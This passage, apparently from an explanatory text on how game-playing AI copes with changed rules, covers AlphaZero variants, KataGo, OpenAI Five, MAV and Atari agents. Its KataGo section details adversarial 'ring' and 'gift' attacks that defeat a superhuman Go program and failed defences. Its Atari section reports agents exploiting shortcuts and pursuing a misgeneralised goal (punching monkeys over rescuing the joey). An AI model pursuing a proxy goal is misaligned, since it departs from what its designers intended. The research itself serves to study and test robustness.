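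MuZero therefore learned the effects of moves, which moves are possible, and what happens at the end of a game. But it still received the list of legal moves for the current position, and the result still came from a real copy of the game. Each game also still had its own training run and its own encoding. A move is encoded as one grid in Go, eight in chess and 11 in shogi, and the chess version receives the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it can predict draws correctly.

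A learned model may even make a rule change harder to handle. If a tournament banned castling, engineers could add the ban to AlphaZero's simulator, which would immediately remove castling from both its play and its search. Its position evaluations would still be based on training games that allowed castling. MuZero searches with a learned model and would get the new list of legal moves only for the current position, so its search could still include castling on later moves until someone retrained it.

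### When the rules of chess change

In *AlphaZero* (2018), a summary for DeepMind's website, the researchers acknowledge that AI systems were still "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks". Chess variants are a natural test of this, since a small rule change leaves the board and pieces the same.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied nine chess variants with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. One variant bans castling, another, called Torpedo, lets pawns advance two squares at any time, and a third lets pawns move sideways. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, using the same settings and a million training steps. Each variant would take about 13 hours at the pace of the original chess run.

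The researchers wanted to find out how good each chess variant would be for human players, so they had no reason to test a classical chess network under the new rules. AlphaZero's original chess encoding would probably have allowed such a test. It lists straight-line moves for every piece, so it includes an output for moving a pawn sideways, but classical training gives the network no reason to use that output.

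Comparing the separately trained players shows how much there was to relearn. Tomašev and colleagues estimated each piece's value by fitting a formula that predicts a game's result from the difference in pieces alone. The values below are in pawns.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
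| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Sideways pawn moves | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

A player who gives up a knight for two pawns loses about a pawn's worth of material in classical chess, but comes out slightly ahead if pawns can move sideways. This resembles concept drift, because the correct assessment of the same position has changed. A network trained on classical chess could misjudge such trades with high confidence.

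The strength of an opening also changes with the rules. The Chigorin Defence is slightly inferior but playable for Black in classical chess. When pawns could also move sideways, White scored 100% against it in a small sample of games at one minute per move.

The researchers also measured how far the networks' first guesses overlap. They converted each network's move probabilities into an effective number of candidate moves:

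candidates = e^H, where H = −Σ p log p

Three equally likely moves count as three candidates, while probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% count as 1.9. A second measure is how many candidates a classical player would have to add to match a player trained on the variant. For the first move in Torpedo, this number is negative. The Torpedo network puts 66% of its probability on advancing the queen's pawn two squares, which is also the classical network's favourite move, at 38%. In a variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, the variant's network puts 60% of its probability on four quiet pawn moves, while the classical network gives them 13%.

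A network trained on classical chess would probably need little retraining for a variant in which stalemate counts as a win, since Kramnik judged that this rule affects little besides certain endgames. It would probably need much more for a variant in which pawns can move sideways. These are guesses based on differences between trained players, not measurements of transfer.

### One network for many versions of Go

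Wu trained a single network, KataGo, to play different versions of Go. During self-play, he randomly varied the board size and three parts of the rules: how to handle repeated positions, whether players may capture their own stones, and how many points the second player receives for moving second. Wu notes that almost all other major reproductions of AlphaZero for Go were built for one board size and one set of rules.

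KataGo's design makes this easier. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every point, so they work on a board of any size. Extra layers compute averages and maximums over the whole board and scale some of the averages according to the board's width.

KataGo can therefore switch rules without retraining, as long as it trained on the new rules. Wu widened the domain in advance, which is possible when designers know which rules might change. His results don't show how KataGo would handle a rule absent from training. Even under familiar rules, opponents later found unusual positions in which it loses.

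Wu also greatly reduced the computing needed for training. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 74 years for ELF. Many of his improvements could work in other games. Others apply only to Go, such as training the network to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game. These speed up learning but make the method less general than AlphaZero's.

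### Carrying a player through game updates

The publisher of a video game can change its rules at any time. Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with its own abilities. Its publisher, Valve, regularly changes the heroes, items and map. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called OpenAI Five for ten months and kept the same network through three major updates. Using a process they called surgery, they modified the trained network more than 20 times in total as the game changed and as they changed the agent's inputs, actions and size.

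The aim of surgery is to fit the network to the new version without losing skill. Suppose one unit computes 0.8 × health + 0.3 × gold, and engineers want to add the time until a certain monster reappears. They give the new input a weight of zero, so the unit's output stays the same whatever the time is. Further training can move the weight away from zero if the information is useful.

To enlarge an ordinary layer, Berner and colleagues gave the new units random incoming weights but outgoing weights of zero, so the units didn't affect the rest of the network at first. This didn't work for the network's memory, whose units feed back into one another. When they doubled its size, they used small random weights instead, making them as large as they could without noticeably weakening the agent. They had no good way to remove inputs, so they kept feeding the network obsolete ones, set to fixed values.

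Surgery on the network can't prepare an agent for new rules, so the agent had to learn them by playing. For some updates, the engineers switched all the training games to the new version, and the old policy was good enough to adapt. Where they could, they introduced a change in a few games first and gradually extended it to the rest. Gradual introduction mattered when they let the agent decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, which a hand-written script had done until then. The agent was worse at this than the script at first, and when the change applied to every game at once, it adapted its whole strategy to games full of bad revivals.

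In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. The team had moved it to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days earlier, which would have been impossible if it had needed retraining from scratch. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents quit early in many of those wins.

Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. The training took two months, so restarting after each of 20 major changes would have taken about 40 months instead of the ten that OpenAI Five took. But Rerun used only a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and beat it in more than 98% of games.

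Surgery therefore saved time, but the old network may have become a handicap. By the end, it was weaker than Rerun, which had started from scratch, and this looks like negative transfer. However, the comparison favours Rerun, because the team trained it with settings and code that had taken ten months to develop. Starting from scratch also caused a problem with the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops to the ground when its owner dies. The item made Rerun worse until the team banned it. OpenAI Five avoided this problem because it had trained for months before the item was introduced.

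The best way to handle change depends partly on the resources needed for training. Worldline's fraud forests are small enough to discard and rebuild every day. OpenAI couldn't do that with a network that took two months to train, so it had to find a way to keep the network.

OpenAI Five's domain was also narrower than the full game. It supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and the team left out several items that let a player control more than one unit. Berner and colleagues tested larger hero pools and found that training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17. But they tested only the early stages of training and evaluated every agent on the smallest pool. The experiment does not show whether an agent could play a hero it had never trained on.

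### Four board games in one network

More recently, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained one model, MAV, to play chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex with a single set of weights (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, 2024). Chess960 is chess with the back-row pieces in one of 960 starting arrangements. By May 2025, the public could play chess against a smaller version of MAV online.

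MAV handles games with incompatible boards by representing every game as text. Its input begins with the name of the game, followed by the position and a request, such as one for the five best moves. The model can then list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and describe the resulting position. A search like AlphaZero's can use these answers to look further ahead.

Unlike AlphaZero, MAV did not learn by self-play. Existing programs built for each game rated the moves in its training data. For chess, Schultz and colleagues converted Stockfish's ratings, in hundredths of a pawn, into winning chances:

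winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × rating))

A one-pawn advantage, rated 100, corresponds to a 59% chance of winning. MAV learned from specialised programs that already played these games well, while AlphaZero needed only the rules.

With 2,000 simulations per move, MAV's chess rating was between those of Stockfish's two highest settings. It was 283 points below the highest, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score about 84%. This result can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, because AlphaZero faced an older version under different time limits. In Connect Four and Hex, Schultz and colleagues compared MAV only with a basic search and with other versions of itself, so its strength in those games is less clear. MAV also couldn't reliably keep track of the position in Hex, so a separate game program had to apply the rules.

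Sharing a network doesn't seem to have hurt MAV's chess. Without search, it was three rating points behind an earlier model by Ruoss and colleagues that had trained on ordinary chess. In Chess960, MAV was 70 points ahead, and Schultz and colleagues think this may be because it had trained on Chess960. At that gap, the earlier model would still score about 40% against MAV, so it remained competitive when the starting position changed, though less so than in ordinary chess.

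This is some evidence of transfer between two very similar games, from the model that trained on only one of them. Schultz and colleagues don't report whether learning chess helped MAV itself learn Hex or Connect Four. To add shogi to MAV, engineers would need a text format for its positions, a program to rate the moves, and more training. AlphaZero could start from the rules but would have to learn the game from scratch.

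## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by unusual positions

A game agent can also fail when nothing about its game has changed. KataGo, the Go program that David Wu trained on many board sizes and rules, is stronger than any human in ordinary play. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program that beat KataGo in almost every game, under rules KataGo had trained on. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

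### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

A cyclic group is a group of connected stones that forms a ring. In the attack, KataGo builds a ring around some of the adversary's stones, while other adversary stones surround the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few empty points left. Instead it plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, until the adversary fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

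Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, analysed a typical game for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by the ninth move. The adversary then set a trap that Pelrine thinks a human would easily have seen and avoided. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before its stones are captured, often until the move before.

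Wu explains the likely mistake in a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually real unless the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a ring, where two eyes that look false may both be real. Wu thinks KataGo's network relies on similar rules of thumb, which are correct for nearly all groups but not for some rings.

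### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by self-play and tree search, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in a similar way, but it played against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

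The researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo, because an adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version. Once it could beat the latest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, measured in visits per move.

The first adversary won in a different way. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary against this patched version, and the new adversary learned the ring attack.

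The ring attack was much harder to stop. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, although that much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

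The attack also carried over to two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but an ordinary player of the adversary's strength would almost never beat either program.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games, learned the attack, and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several leading programs.

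### Average and worst-case skill

These results show the difference between average and worst-case skill. Let w(o) be a program's win rate against opponent o, and P(o) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent:

average skill = Σ P(o) w(o)

worst-case skill = the lowest w(o) for any possible opponent

Suppose one in every 1,000 of KataGo's opponents used the ring attack and beat it 97% of the time, while KataGo won every game against the others. Its average win rate would be about 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate would be at most 3%. The worst case could be even lower, since nobody can test every possible opponent.

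A program can rank highly and still have such a weakness, because winning at Go is not always transitive. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, but the adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs.

KataGo's average play is still superhuman. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a match against it but won the match 2–1, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Shin chose the handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), so KataGo's lead may be smaller than they believed. But three games is a small sample, and Shin was not confident that he could keep winning with two stones.

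The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while an amateur who knew the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The attack makes a rare kind of position common without changing the rules or the correct moves, so it is a covariate shift. The opponent causes this shift on purpose, much as a fraudster looks for payments that a detector will approve.

### Three attempts at a defence

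In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes an ordinary player could correct, that would take substantial resources to attack, and that could correct its own mistakes when given more search.

The first defence was added to KataGo's training in December 2022, when Wu began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with a ring attack under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found new versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended network, and it then used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

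Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks and got similar results. A further-trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, but another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings, won 75% of games against the May 2024 network, and still won 56% at 65,536 visits.

They also found a "gift attack", which doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

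The second defence was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually beat every adversary it had trained against.

They then trained a new adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early checkpoint that did not yet use rings, but it learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% as much computing as the defender's. This comparison overstates the attack's efficiency, because about three-quarters of the defender's total came from KataGo's original training, before the nine rounds began.

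The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, so Wu had suggested that they might learn to judge a group's safety locally, in a way that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced them with a vision transformer, which can compare any two points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 visits, the transformer played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary trained to attack it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using ring-shaped groups.

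The table shows how often each attack won at different levels of search by the defender. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defender | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
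| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The original adversary's share is 10% here because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computing than Wang and colleagues did. The 467% for the vision transformer includes the original adversary's training. Adapting that adversary took less computing than training the transformer, but still a substantial amount.

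The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The undefended network lost 82% of 50 games even with a million visits per move, while the May 2024 network lost 56% with about a fifteenth as much search. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training no longer helped it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all of them. The difficulty is finding the attacks, which in their arms race took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

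Extra safety may also reduce ordinary skill. After the nine rounds, the defender lost 66% of its games against the network it started from when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 rating points.

None of the defences made KataGo as reliable as a person in these positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would respond correctly to their attacks virtually every time. The correct response to a ring attack is usually just to capture the stones inside the ring. Human experts could also carry out several of the attacks against the defended programs.

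### Why the gap survives training

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore certain positions, because its opponent chooses moves the same way. If both copies evaluate rings as safe, neither tries to capture one, and the games provide no evidence that the evaluation is wrong. Wu also thinks rings are very rare in KataGo's training games.

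This explanation is an inference. The vision transformer experiment shows that the weakness doesn't depend on convolutional layers, but that network also learned by self-play. Training a comparable network against a varied group of opponents would test the explanation more directly. The researchers did not do this, but they suggest such training as a possible defence.

Another experiment suggests that self-play isn't the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. On positions from 24 recorded games by the original adversary, the convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70%, even though it had not learned by self-play. Rings may be rare in human games too. For the second network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers,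 the figure was 24%. The type of network may matter after all, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against theirs, and KataGo's defended networks had also resisted the original attack before new adversaries beat them.

There is better evidence that the closed ring itself triggers the mistake. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the rest of the fight the same, KataGo stopped misjudging many of them. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed only by a stone that completed a ring. The activity was similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 it differed strongly in a few places. Training on ring positions changed the network in a similar way at those places. This helps locate the mistake inside the network but doesn't explain why training produced it.

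Rarity doesn't fully explain the weakness either, because the defended networks were trained on many rings and still failed on new ones. To a human, the versions of the attack differ only slightly, for example in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Wu points out that these features combine with the number of empty points, the types of eyes and the other groups in the fight, so there are far too many cases for a training set to cover. A person can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of almost every variation.

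### KataGo in 2026

In the 2026 interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make such a network reliable in every case.

KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. According to its training website, the first official version to support them came out on July 29, 2026. Self-play began switching to them in late August, and the strongest network is now a transformer. The failure of the earlier vision transformer is only weak evidence that this change won't remove the weakness by itself, because that network had about 1% as much training as the May 2024 version of KataGo. No one appears to have published results from training a new adversary against the new networks.

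## Atari agents tested on easier versions of their own games

Researchers trained an opponent to find KataGo's weakness, but many agents that play Atari video games fail after just a small change that makes the game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made such changes and compared agents with people. The people usually scored higher than on the original games, while the agents often lost most of their score.

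### How deep Q-learning works

The best-known Atari agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015. It takes in the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each possible action, such as moving left or firing. The number, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on playing as usual. Later rewards count for less in this total. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a point scored 100 steps from now counts as 0.37 points.

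The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one in order to explore. After each step, the training program compares the estimate with what happened next:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α (target − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent just received, γ is the discount, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action in the next state, s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

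Suppose a DQN playing Pong estimates that moving up is worth 0.50. It moves up and scores nothing, but its best estimate in the next state is 0.70. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.693 − 0.50) ≈ 0.519. Over many games, these updates carry the value of a point back to the moves that led to it.

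If the estimates were stored in a table, this update would change a single entry. In a DQN, the training program adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap, which also changes the estimates for other screens. This allows the agent to play from screens it hasn't seen before. But the update rule doesn't determine which features of the screen the estimates depend on, so they can depend on any feature that predicts reward in training.

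The same design and settings work for dozens of games, but researchers train a separate network for each game and usually test it on that game. Later agents reached superhuman scores on every game in the standard Atari collection, though those scores don't measure how well the agents play when a game changes.

### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the first to score 21 points wins. The computer's paddle moves up or down toward the ball, so its height is usually close to the ball's. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following either the ball or its opponent's paddle, and training rewards both equally.

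For example, imagine an agent that moves to a weighted average of the two heights:

target height = w × ball + (1 − w) × opponent

Suppose an agent moves to a weighted average of the ball's height, with weight w, and the opponent's height, with weight 1 − w. If both are at height 100, the agent moves to 100 whatever w is. If the opponent stays at 40 while the ball flies to 100, an agent with w = 0.3 moves to 58 and misses. A real network is more complicated, but its training data contain the same ambiguity.

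Blüml and colleagues created this situation by editing the game's memory, because the source code of Atari games is not public. They found the memory cell for the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, their program reset the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the opponent stood still until the agent hit the ball. DQN had been winning by 19 points on average but now lost by 15.

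This kind of shortcut is hard to find by inspecting the agent. Maps of the pixels that influence its decisions highlight the ball and both paddles, just as one would expect if it played Pong properly.

### Why an easier game is a sharper test

An agent that fails on a harder version of its game may lack a skill it never needed before. Testing on an easier version rules out that explanation. An agent that had learned to follow the ball would do at least as well against an opponent that keeps stopping, so an agent that does much worse must have learned something else.

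This argument holds only if the new version is easier for someone who plays as intended, so Blüml and colleagues also tested people. Even then, a lower score isn't enough to tell what the agent had learned. In Pong, the researchers removed a cue they already suspected the agent relied on. In other games, the agent may have relied on a different cue, or may have had no useful response to an unfamiliar screen.

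### Fifteen games, played by agents and people

The collection of altered games is called HackAtari. It had 50 variants of 16 games when it was first released (*HackAtari*, 2024) and more than 224 variants of 33 games by 2025. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games. The standard agents had each trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play.

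To compare the agents with people, the researchers chose 15 games and one variant of each. They recruited players online, and 160 completed the study. The analysis included 128 of them after exclusions, although the paper also gives the number as 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the variant for 15 minutes.

The table shows average scores before and after eight of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are reinforcement learning methods that train a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

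| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent keeps stopping | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
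| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. With the cars stopped, people doubled their score, while DQN never got across. IMPALA did slightly better than in the original game, but its score fell to 11 in a second variant with the cars stopped in other places. PPO scored 8 in the first variant and 39 in the second. The agents' success therefore depended on exactly where the cars were stopped.

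People improved on 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, whose variants aren't clearly easier than the originals. The Ms. Pac-Man variant has a new maze, which may be just as hard as the old one. The Bank Heist variant replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player, although robbing a bank earns more. People's average score fell from 269 to 242 on the Bank Heist variant, and every agent that played from raw pixels scored zero.

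To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measured each player's change relative to random play:

change = [(V − Rᵥ) − (O − Rₒ)] / |O − Rₒ|

O and V are the player's scores on the original and the variant, and Rₒ and Rᵥ are the scores of random play. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both. DQN's lead over random play fell from 39.6 points on the original to 5.6 on the variant, a change of −86%. People's lead rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a change of +55%. These percentages measure how well each player's skill carried over to the variant, not who played better. People still lost the variant by 12 points on average, only three points better than DQN.

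This also explains how IMPALA, which coped best of the standard agents, could lose more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games and still average above expert human players across all the variants. In Breakout, for instance, it lost three-quarters of its score, but the remaining 76 points are about two and a half times the expert score of 30.5. Bowling appears to be one of the 10 losses even though IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, because random play scored 90 on the variant.

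Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training procedure may explain its advantage. They didn't test the procedure's effect separately from that of IMPALA's network, which was more complex than the other agents' networks.

Some failures came from the agent's goal rather than from a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. The agents had learned to punch monkeys, so removing the monkeys made the rescue safe but took away the agents' main source of points. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

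The researchers also tested agents that received the objects on the screen, such as the position of each paddle, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but gameplay changes often did. The best of them, SCoBots, used decision trees and lost less than 30% of their performance on nine of the 15 games. A list of objects removes irrelevant detail, but in Pong the list includes the opponent's paddle, so the agent can still learn to follow it.

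### How fair the human comparison is

An agent has to learn everything from the pixels and the score, whereas people already know that moving cars are dangerous and that a red boxer fights like a white one. In Freeway, the instructions also told players that all the cars were stopped.

People also kept learning during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. People always played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original, so some of their improvement could come from practice. Some of the averages are also very uncertain because only eight or nine people played each game. In Amidar, a maze game, people's average score rose from 115 on the original to 360 on the variant, but the 95% confidence intervals were 46 to 220 and 52 to 930.

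These problems make the study a poor comparison of human and machine learning. They matter less for its main purpose, which was to check that someone who understood the original game could play the variants. In Freeway, for example, the intervals were 12 to 22 crossings before the change and 32 to 39 after it.

The study measured only zero-shot performance, so it can't show how quickly the agents would recover with further training. An agent that needs a few minutes of play to adjust to a red paddle has a much smaller problem than one that must relearn the game from scratch. Researchers could compare agents with people more fairly by letting both practise on the variant and measuring how long each takes to regain its old score.

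### Games that never varied in training

The agents had trained on a single version of each game, so their training did not reward them for handling other versions. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied this problem using the game Amidar in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Amidar, the player earns points the first time it walks along each line of a grid, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers built their own copy of the game so they could change one thing at a time.

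In one test, researchers marked a single line segment as already walked before the game began, creating a starting position that no sequence of moves in the original game could have produced. The change put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its score fell about tenfold. When the researchers marked several segments or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a single segment.

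The agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward, help explain this. They were about right on average in ordinary play but consistently too high in the altered games. The agent played worst from the altered positions that produced the least familiar activity in the network's last layer. This fits better with the agent failing to recognise the situation than with its being misled by a particular cue.

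Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the changed versions to check whether the changes had made the game harder. Agents trained with filled segments reached 77% of the normal score, and those trained with random starting points reached 90%, so most of the original agent's drop in score on these versions was avoidable. But an agent trained with some enemies removed reached only 14%. A change that seems to simplify a game for a person may not make it easier for this kind of learning.

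Starting each training game with 50 random actions gave the agent more varied experience and nearly doubled its reward in all the altered games. Training for longer on the standard game slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with changes, and some smaller networks did better than the full-sized one. Part of the failure therefore comes from how people train these agents rather than from a fixed limit of deep Q-learning.

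A year earlier, researchers at the company Vicarious had tested agents on altered versions of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The changes included raising the paddle and adding a wall. A standard deep agent did badly, while the researchers' own system, Schema Networks, did much better. Schema Networks received objects instead of pixels and learned rules of cause and effect that it could use for planning. Witty and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can handle unfamiliar states if it has a suitable representation, but they add that nobody had yet shown this for deep agents that learn from pixels.

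### Rewriting the games instead of editing memory

Editing a game's memory might create situations that its programmers never intended. For example, repeatedly forcing a paddle back to its old position could have odd effects elsewhere in the game, and these might cause an agent to fail.

In *JAXtari*, which shares several authors with HackAtari, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they could change the rules in the source code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on variants without further training. Performance still fell on most variants, including some that simplified the game and some that changed only its appearance. The agents also found the same shortcuts in the rewritten versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals.

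This makes memory editing an unlikely explanation for the general pattern. It doesn't rule out the objection that the screens were unfamiliar, since a rewritten variant is just as new to the agent. Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their variants change the game's objective or difficulty and so are not clean tests of generalisation.

The rewritten games run much faster, and an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This makes it practical to vary the colours and rules throughout training. Delfosse and colleagues recommend doing so but have yet to report how well it works on their variants.

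### Positions relative to the player

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the agent instead of its training games. Their agent, ORBiT, receives object positions measured from the player's character, rather than from a corner of the screen as most object-based agents do.

Suppose the player is in row 3, column 4, and a cauldron worth points is in row 3, column 9. The cauldron's relative position is (3 − 3, 9 − 4) = (0, 5), which means it is five columns to the player's right. If everything moves down two rows, the positions become (5, 4) and (5, 9), but the difference is still (0, 5). ORBiT receives the same input in both situations, so it has to learn the right move only once, while an agent given positions measured from a corner has to learn it separately for each.

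The researchers trained the agents on 13 games and tested them without further training. They shifted the whole picture in one test and used HackAtari variants in the other. Each test covered ten of the games.

| Agent | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss on HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, PPO | 88% | 7% |
| Positions from corner, simple network | 44% | 62% |
| Positions from corner, transformer | 50% | 30% |
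| Positions from player, simple network | 5% | 7% |
| Positions from player, transformer (ORBiT) | 1% | 4% |

Relative positions made a large difference to the object-based agents with both types of network. ORBiT also outscored the same transformer with corner-based positions on the original games, 1.10 to 0.54, where 1 is human level.

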